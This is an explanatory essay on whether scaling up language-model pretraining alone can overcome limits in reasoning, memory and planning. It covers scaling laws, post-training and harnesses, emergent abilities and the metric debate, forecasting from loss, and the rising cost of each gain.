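# Whether scaling up pretraining can by itself overcome the limits of language models in reasoning, memory and planning

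## What pretraining is, and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. In pretraining, the first stage of building such a model, the network learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. This may take months for a large commercial model. Later stages adapt the model to answer questions, work through mathematics or operate other software. Since 2020 researchers have known that predictions improve by a regular amount as models get larger and train on more text. They disagree over whether scaling up pretraining further can produce models that reason, plan and remember well enough to carry out long tasks, or whether something else is also needed.

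### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, a probability of coming next. After the words "The train to Leeds leaves from platform", a good model spreads nearly all of the probability across several numbers. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text.

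*Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), points out that a model's input differs between training and use. In training, the model always reads the true text, even after a poor prediction. In use, there is no true text to read, so the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's own earlier output therefore becomes part of its input.

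The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is the loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token, on text held out from training. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. If a model gives the true token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, its loss over the three tokens is the average of 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given equal probability to four possible tokens each time. Lower is better for both measures, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every true token a probability of 1.

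Loss figures from different laboratories can't be compared directly. Different tokenizers split the same sentence into different pieces, so equally good predictions give different average losses per token. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a measure that avoids this problem, bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens.

### The two scaling laws

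Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as training grows. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, and counted the cost in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, two for the prediction and four for the correction. A model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text therefore needs about $C = 6ND$ operations, which is its pretraining compute. Where compute was the only constraint, with enough data and the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

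$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constant $C_c$ depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The improvement is smooth and predictable, but slow. The formula clearly fails at very large amounts of compute, because it lets the loss fall towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and expected the curve to flatten before then.

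Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses to

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The term in $N$ is the penalty for having a model of finite size. The term in $D$ is the penalty for having trained it on a finite amount of text, in a finite number of steps. Both shrink towards zero as size and data grow, and $E$ is what remains.

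$E$ is a lower limit on loss because text is not fully predictable. The words before "platform" don't determine which platform the Leeds train leaves from, so even an ideal predictor has to spread its probability over several numbers, which raises its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues identify $E$ with the entropy of natural text, meaning the average uncertainty that such a predictor would still have. This limit on loss does not imply a limit on ability. The formula leaves open how much skill a model would gain by eliminating the last few hundredths of a nat above $E$, and much of the dispute over scaling depends on the size of that gain.

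The fitted constants are less certain than their decimal places imply. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and refitted the same formula. They got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published exponents had lost precision in rounding. The estimate of the floor, $E$, therefore changed by more than a tenth of a nat on roughly the same data, a reminder that $E$ is extrapolated and has not been measured.

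What changed practice was the balance between $N$ and $D$. At a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best split is the point at which a small proportional shift from one to the other gains nothing, and setting the derivative of the formula to zero under $C = 6ND$ gives the condition

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that if the two exponents are about equal, the best $N$ and the best $D$ both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so the ratio between them hardly changes with the budget. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer, while Hoffmann and colleagues would make each about 3.2 times larger.

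They trace part of the disagreement to how the size of the parameter updates was scheduled. Developers normally shrink the updates as a run nears its end, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, regardless of training length. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point, so their comparison misjudged the effect of different amounts of data.

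Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text; Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Gopher a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.13, because it was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla's penalties are both about 0.08, which lowers the total from about 0.18 to 0.16. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

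The rule of 20 minimises loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use of a model has a reason to make it smaller and train it for longer. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which had about 1,900 tokens of training text per parameter. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how much pretraining it received.

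The formula is mainly used to forecast large runs from small ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits it to the original data and finds that it describes the whole set well, but that its forecasts become less accurate as the gap in compute between the small and large runs widens.

### From base model to agent

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Any later training is called post-training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a typical order of steps for it, though recipes vary.

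Developers first fine-tune the model by collecting examples of the behaviour they want, such as instructions with good responses or problems with worked solutions, and training the model to predict them. This works much like pretraining but uses far less text, selected more carefully. Many developers then have people or other models compare answers, and train the model to favour the preferred ones.

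In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. In the form most relevant here, the model produces several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the better answers in the group more probable and the worse ones less so. This requires a way to check answers, but no demonstrations of how to reach them.

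Developers can also use compute after training, when the model is run. This is called inference compute, and it is separate from the compute used for pretraining. A model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and each extra token requires another run of the network. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. Users can also have a model try a problem several times and keep the best attempt.

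The last layer is the harness, an ordinary program that runs around the model. A base model or a reasoning model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The harness assembles the text the model reads, runs any commands it finds in the output, and adds the results to the text for the next round. It also selects what to drop when the text outgrows the context window, the amount a model can read at one time. The model and harness together make an agent, which can pursue a task over many rounds without a person intervening.

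When an agent completes an afternoon's work, the result depends on all these layers. The finished work alone does not show which layer was responsible, so it is not enough reason to credit the size of the underlying model or the newest layer.

### Four abilities in one task

People on different sides of the argument sometimes mean different things by reasoning, planning and memory. An example helps to define all three. Suppose a company gives an agent a report that invoices issued on the last day of a month show the wrong total. The agent has access to the program's code and can run it.

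Reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the available information supports but does not state. The agent finds that only last-day invoices are wrong, and that each is short by exactly one day's charges. It infers that a date comparison leaves out the final day.

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions in advance by considering their consequences. The company's tax report also uses the faulty function, so repairing the function will change figures in the report. An agent that plans identifies this before changing anything and decides to write a test, then repair the function, then check the tax report.

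Execution means carrying out the steps correctly, including noticing when one has gone wrong. The repair may take dozens of easy edits and commands, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the result.

Memory means keeping information and retrieving it when the task requires it. The agent's parameters hold what it learned in training about how programming languages handle dates. The manager's instruction not to touch the customer database is in the context window, perhaps a hundred pages back. Neither place contains the fact that the same customer's invoices broke in the same way last spring, unless the harness keeps notes or somebody trains the model further.

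The separation matters because the same failure can have different causes. An agent that deletes customer records in the third hour of a job may have planned badly, or it may have planned well but lost the instruction when the harness trimmed the text. More pretraining might fix only one of these problems.

### The strict question and the wider question

People often use the same words to ask two different questions. The strict question is whether more pretraining alone, without chain of thought, RL or a harness, would remove the limits on reasoning, memory and planning. The wider question is whether more pretraining is the main driver of progress once developers apply the usual post-training and harness.

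The strict and wider questions can have different answers. If a much larger base model still could not do long calculations in a single step, but gained far more from RL than a small one did, the answer to the strict question would be no, while the answer to the wider one might well be yes. The strict question matters to someone who wonders whether text prediction is enough for intelligence, while someone who has to divide a budget between pretraining and RL needs an answer to the wider one.

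Base models can write out intermediate steps when the prompt invites it, because their training text includes worked solutions. The strict question rules this out only by stipulating how the models are tested. Without a harness, a model also cannot attempt the invoice repair, so evidence on the strict question has to come from short tests and from losses, such as those OpenAI published for its base models in November 2026. Measures of long tasks, such as the time horizons of the evaluation organisation METR, apply to the whole stack and are mainly evidence on the wider question.

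Both questions are hard to answer in practice because hardly anyone scales compute and leaves everything else alone. Even the comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla is not fully controlled, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the numerical precision of the stored weights, the tokenizer and the mixture of training text. They report that the changes to the optimiser and the precision improved results by themselves. Developers of commercial models likely change more between generations, and they seldom publish what they changed.

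Researchers handle this with effective compute, which counts a more efficient recipe as if it were more compute. *When will language models be good enough?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a given number of operations achieves what would have taken eight times as many two years earlier. Effective compute is useful for forecasting, but it makes claims about scaling ambiguous. If a model improves because its developers cleaned the data, effective compute rises while pretraining compute stays the same, and a person who attributes the gain to "scaling" is counting better methods as part of scaling. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in the classical laws was always an abstraction of this sort, which left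 out many details of how the work is done, and that this is why the laws carry over from one technical regime to the next.

The training data also make it harder to say what pretraining "alone" means. Van Duijn and colleagues describe developers who begin pretraining with general web text and later shift towards mathematics and code to improve performance on harder problems. If such a corpus includes solutions written by an earlier reasoning model, the new model learns through next-token prediction some of what the earlier one gained from RL, so "alone" describes only the new model's training method and not the source of its skill.

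The claim that scaling has stopped working can mean two things, which a forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, distinguishes. The scaling law could be false because loss has begun to depend on compute in some new way. Or the law could still hold, but developers could no longer use it to make better models, for example because they had run out of text. Reports that scaling has hit a wall often don't specify which.

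There are three competing positions on this question. The first is that getting better at predicting text requires more and more of the abilities that produced it, so further pretraining will keep bringing new ones. The second is that pretraining still helps but each gain takes more resources than the last, so most progress now comes from RL, inference compute and better harnesses. The third is that some of the limits come from the models' architecture or the way they learn, and no amount of additional pretraining will remove them.

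## The case that better prediction brings new abilities

The case for more pretraining begins with the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of research and concluded that methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. Built-in knowledge usually helped at first, but progress then levelled off. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Go programs followed about twenty years later with search and self-play, and statistical methods replaced hand-built knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision.

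Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, does not mention next-token prediction. He expects two methods, search and learning, to scale without limit, and he wants agents that can make discoveries rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing is arguably closer to the second kind. Sutton is sceptical of language models, according to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 interview with the chief executive of Anthropic. In Patel's paraphrase of the objection, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. The bitter lesson is therefore a reason to bet on computation in general, but spending that computation on text prediction needs a separate argument.

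### Why predicting text might require understanding it

Gwern made that argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. People write about causes, objects and other people's motives, and these shape what they write. A model can eliminate many of its prediction errors by learning superficial patterns such as spelling. Once it has learned those, more and more of the remaining errors are ones it can eliminate only by representing what the text is about.

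Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, describes this process using bits per character, which is the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters instead of tokens. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur reduces this to about 5, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together takes it below 3. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People who do the same guessing task reach about 0.7.

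The gains in this last stretch look negligible as numbers. In a sentence of about 70 characters in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" wastes one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Forgetting that a character who was alive ten sentences ago is still alive affects the average even less, by Gwern's estimate less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character. Gwern argues that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the loss that remains late in training comes from rare places where prediction takes logic, causal knowledge or a grasp of what somebody is plotting. If that's right, removing the last hundredths of a nat above the floor $E$ could greatly improve ability.

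Gwern argues that a network memorises examples at first, but later learns a general rule because the rule is simpler than memorising them all. A short table of sums is simpler than a procedure for addition. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and the web contains sums of many other lengths. The table has to grow with the data while the procedure stays the same size, so the procedure eventually becomes the simpler way to predict the text. If the network switches over a short stretch of training, the ability to add appears suddenly.

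GPT-3 seemed to support this. It had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had designed it to do so. Its loss followed the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had measured on smaller models.

Gwern did not find the thesis convincing as pure argument. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but many methods solve AI in theory and need impossibly large computers in practice. There might not be enough text in the world for a model to pick up subtle abilities from the noise. The network might keep learning facts without ever learning to abstract, or its architecture might be incapable of abstraction at any size. GPT-3 made these worries look less serious. The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* objects to this step, arguing that the enthusiasts' case, in its most common form,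 relies entirely on GPT-3 having been meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. One improvement is weak evidence for a trend. Later models have brought many more improvements, but they also had far more post-training, so their gains can't be cleanly attributed to scaling up pretraining.

### How separate skills can add up to a smooth curve

The loss falls smoothly, though one might expect it to fall in steps if abilities appear at particular points. A later forum comment, evidently also Gwern's, in the thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, suggests that the smooth curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, each too small to see.

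Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the same idea into mathematics. Suppose that text draws on a long list of separate skills, that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose also that the $k$-th skill on the list comes up with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that each missing skill adds a fixed penalty whenever the text calls for it. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills then has a loss above the floor of

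$$L(n) - E \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The loss is a power law in the number of skills learned, even though each skill is learned all at once. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, the loss is also a power law in model size, like the size term that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. With their exponent of 0.34, a model with ten times the parameters would learn ten times as many skills, but that part of its loss would fall only to about 46% of what it was.

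Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with these properties, made up of small logic problems of varying frequency. Networks learned the individual problems abruptly while their average loss fell smoothly. Real language models improved abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others. Their model therefore shows that smooth loss and sudden abilities are compatible, but it does not show that language consists of separate skills. It also complicates forecasting, because the order in which skills are learned depends on how often each one helps to predict text, which need not match how much people want it.

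### The base model as the source of ability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most direct recent version of this argument in a post OpenAI published in November 2026. He describes pretraining as training a compressor. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, which is the model's loss on that token in base 2. Better prediction therefore means a smaller file, so prediction and compression are equivalent tasks. He argues that the hard-to-predict abilities arise in the base model, and that later methods such as prompting, fine-tuning and RL elicit abilities already latent in it.

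Pachocki points to the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt. GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought, which is why OpenAI went on to train reasoning models. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before it upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and groundbreaking results followed. He stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss.

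Almost everything about OpenAI's models improved over the same years, which makes the effect of lower loss hard to isolate. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account of the mathematical results but doubts how much of the jump the lower loss caused. OpenAI concedes in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity. The loss was also measured on OpenAI's own code, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so it is at best an indirect sign of mathematical skill. Researchers at Google DeepMind say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove accuracy. A good predictor of human writing also has to predict the mistakes people commonly make.

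Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a broader view, which he dates to *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, a document he wrote in 2017. He told Patel that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic factors, including the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. Next-token prediction and RL are both such objectives. He said that pretraining was still bringing gains and that RL now scaled in the same way.

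Amodei emphasises the breadth of training data. He recalls that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on pages from across the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern by performing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. Amodei expects RL to generalise in a similar way as developers move from mathematics competitions to a wider range of tasks.

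His later statements are more about speed. "We don't see anything slowing down," he told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. His latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation to limit the pace and describes AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He doesn't single out pretraining as the cause in any of these statements. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is more guarded. She says that staff expected the pace to slow every year and were wrong every year, but that it isn't guaranteed to continue, according to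 The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended scaling at Stanford in 2026. He said a generation of researchers had held the field back because they were too confident about what scaling couldn't do, and that betting against it now "feels quite misguided" (The Decoder, *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*). He pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture as proof that language models can find new knowledge. That result came from a finished system, so it doesn't show how much the base model contributed and how much came from later training. Altman also conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that call for a lot of judgment.

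### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples from published tests.

One was arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication after a few worked examples in the prompt. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero. Accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations of pretraining compute. In Google's LaMDA family, the same rise came at 68 billion parameters and about $10^{23}$ operations. The compute needed therefore depends on more than the task. It differed about fivefold between the two families, presumably because of their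 data and training methods.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also discusses Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better even at their largest sizes, trained with around $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. GPT-3's developers had suspected the architecture, because the model reads only from left to right and comparing two sentences might require reading in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, also reads only from left to right, and it scored above chance. This is probably the best single precedent for people who expect larger models to overcome present limits that look structural.

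The improvement may have been less sudden than it looks, because developers train only a few sizes of each model. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters, so the improvement could have been gradual across a ninefold range of compute and still have looked like a jump on the chart.

### When the metric creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

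| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

Per-token accuracy improves steadily down the table, while whole-answer accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would most likely get none right, and a researcher would record that it lacks the ability.

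Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in several ways. They rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, and the jump became a gradual improvement. They also used larger sets of questions and found that the smaller models had been doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two kinds of scoring, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for a near miss. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

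This is a strong objection to treating a jump on a chart as evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but a much weaker one to the jump's importance. In the invoice example, a total with nine out of ten digits correct is still wrong and doesn't help the customer. A user can therefore experience a real threshold even when the underlying skill improves gradually. The same multiplication applies to the steps of a long task. The objection mostly changes the prospect of forecasting. If there is gradual improvement to measure, a developer who measures it should see the ability coming.

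Compounding over tokens also can't explain every case. An answer in Word in Context is a single choice, so there is no series of token probabilities to multiply. The metric might still hide improvement, because it records only which option the model rates higher. The model's probability for the right option could rise from 0.30 to 0.45 without changing its answer.

### Thresholds of loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether thresholds remain when the metric changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture, and tested them at many points during training. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute.

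Models with equal losses got about the same score, whether they were small and had trained for a long time or large and had trained briefly. On some tasks scores improved from the start, but on others, including the MMLU exam questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with smooth metrics, such as the probability the model gives to the correct choice.

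This is better evidence for Pachocki's position than the history of OpenAI's models, because the data and methods stayed the same while the loss changed. It also rebuts the strong version of the metric objection, that smooth scoring should make every threshold disappear. A plausible explanation for the remaining thresholds is that some tasks require several skills. A model that can add but can't work out from a story which numbers to add will do badly on word problems, and partial credit for the final answer won't show that it can add.

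The result depends on everything that Du and colleagues held constant. Their 2.2 and OpenAI's 0.76 come from different text and different tokenizers, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Even within one laboratory, adding more mathematics to the training data could improve mathematical skill while barely changing the loss on general text. Du and colleagues also located their thresholds by looking at models that had already crossed them.

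### Forecasting a task from the loss

A more demanding test is to predict a large model's score on a task before anyone trains it. Researchers usually first use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from the losses of small models, and then convert that loss into a score using a second curve, also fitted on small models.

Forecasts like this have sometimes worked. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast was close for most groups of problems. But OpenAI had excluded the fifteen hardest problems, and it measured the average logarithm of the success rate, which shows small improvements that a simple pass mark would hide. The report also says that GPT-4 did better than earlier models on a task about judging whether a past bet was wise, reversing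 a trend in which models had got worse as they grew.

Performance is less predictable across a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance scaled predictably on only 39% of tasks. On the rest, it rose suddenly, fell, fluctuated or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different held-out text, could completely change the pattern.

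In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) found that one reason is the way multiple-choice tests are scored. Suppose a larger model raises its probability for the right answer from 0.3 to 0.4, which improves its loss on that answer. If its probability for a tempting wrong answer also rises from 0.2 to 0.5, it now picks the wrong one. The score depends partly on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct text does not measure. Each step in calculating accuracy from probabilities further weakens the link with scale.

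In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted accuracy directly to the training budget, instead of first predicting the loss and then predicting accuracy from it. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law in the logarithm of accuracy fitted several common benchmarks and extrapolated better than the two-stage method, whose errors compound. These results are limited to models of up to 17 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and to benchmarks on which small models already have some success.

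Abilities that small models show no sign of are harder to predict. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability emerge in models that would otherwise have scored at chance. They measured how the point of emergence shifted with the amount of fine-tuning data, and used this to estimate where it would lie with none. In some cases this predicted emergence in models with up to four times the compute. The compute needed for a given performance is estimated to halve every eight months, so a fourfold gain in efficiency takes about sixteen months, even before developers buy more hardware. The method gives useful warning, but that is far from a forecast of what a model a hundred times larger will do.

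### Expecting surprises without knowing which

Past emergence is good evidence against the common inference that if today's models can't do something at all, larger ones won't be able to either. Early results would have supported that inference about Word in Context and about arithmetic, where models improved steadily while their scores stayed near zero, and it would have been wrong both times. Anyone who makes the same argument about a present failure should explain why this one is different.

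The emergence of some abilities doesn't imply that a particular missing one will arrive. Collections of emergent abilities consist of tasks on which large models improved, so they can't show how often a task with flat scores stays flat. Estimating that would require listing failures in advance and then counting how many of them later models overcame. thezvi reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's chart, observed that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If nobody could say beforehand that mathematical research would emerge at a loss of about 0.76, knowing that it did tells us little about the loss at which the next ability will appear.

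OpenAI and Anthropic also expect new abilities without claiming to know what they will be. In its post, OpenAI anticipates further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and Pachocki adds that he does not know what they will be. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that emergent capabilities might become apparent only after it had deployed a model.

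A forecast about a specific ability needs a reason specific to it, such as a graded measure on which smaller models are already improving, or an argument that predicting text rewards the ability often enough for a network to learn it. Such an argument is hard to make for the judgment on very long tasks that Altman finds lacking. People seldom write down months of work decision by decision, with the mistakes left in, so models get little training on predicting such records. A model might still learn that kind of judgment from shorter records, or from histories and biographies, as GPT-2 learned regression from web pages. This is possible under the prediction argument, but the argument provides no way to estimate the loss at which it would happen.

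## The case that each gain costs more than the last

Many researchers accept the scaling laws but doubt that larger pretraining runs are the best way to improve models, because the cost rises so steeply. On the curve Kaplan and colleagues measured, cutting the loss by another 11% takes ten times the compute. At constant prices, a developer who pays $100 million for one such step pays $1 billion for the next and $10 billion for the one after.

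### What it costs to halve the loss

The millionfold cost of halving the loss under Kaplan's law is misleading, because that law has no floor. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues allows a fairer calculation, the cost of halving only the reducible loss, which is the part above $E$ that a better model could still remove. If developers choose the best model size for every budget, the penalties for size and data shrink together, and the reducible loss follows

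$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The original constants give an exponent of 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute. The constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues give 0.178, or about 49 times. Both multiples are far below a million, but each further halving multiplies the compute by the same factor and removes half as much loss as the one before. The table starts from Chinchilla and uses the refitted constants.

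| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Chinchilla's | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 1 | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 49 | 0.08 | 1.90 |
| 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2,400 | 0.04 | 1.86 |
| 7 × 10²⁸ | 120,000 | 0.02 | 1.84 |

The last step lowers the total loss by about 1%. GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the second row. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and commercial training methods have improved since, so they give only a rough sense of proportion.

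### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known version of this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. On Kaplan's figures, the required compute then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow as a fixed power of what they want, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind. The usual charts make this growth hard to see because both axes are logarithmic and the compute axis covers many more orders of magnitude than the loss axis.

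Ord doesn't think better algorithms solve this problem. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. This lowers the constant in the scaling curve but doesn't change the exponent, so the next gain still takes many times more compute than the last.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times the compute, and that halving it again would take a million times more. This is too pessimistic if "error" means only the part a better model could remove, because halving that part takes 49 to 91 times the compute. No amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's total estimated loss of 1.98, since about 1.82 of it comes from the unpredictability of text itself.

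Ord finds progress per dollar poor but progress per year impressive. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute, and users could plainly see the improvement each time. Companies could multiply their spending by thousands because it had started low. A system able to do half of all human work would be worth almost any training bill, and financial returns may grow much faster than accuracy. He expects progress to depend on how long the money, chips and text last.

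Diminishing returns in loss can't show that scaling is becoming less effective now, because a power law has always implied them and they were just as steep when GPT-3 surprised everybody. The dispute is over what a small fall in loss is worth, which the reciprocal of the loss doesn't measure. Ten times the compute might be well worth the money if the resulting 11% fall in loss produced a model that could do original research, but not if it produced only slightly smoother prose.

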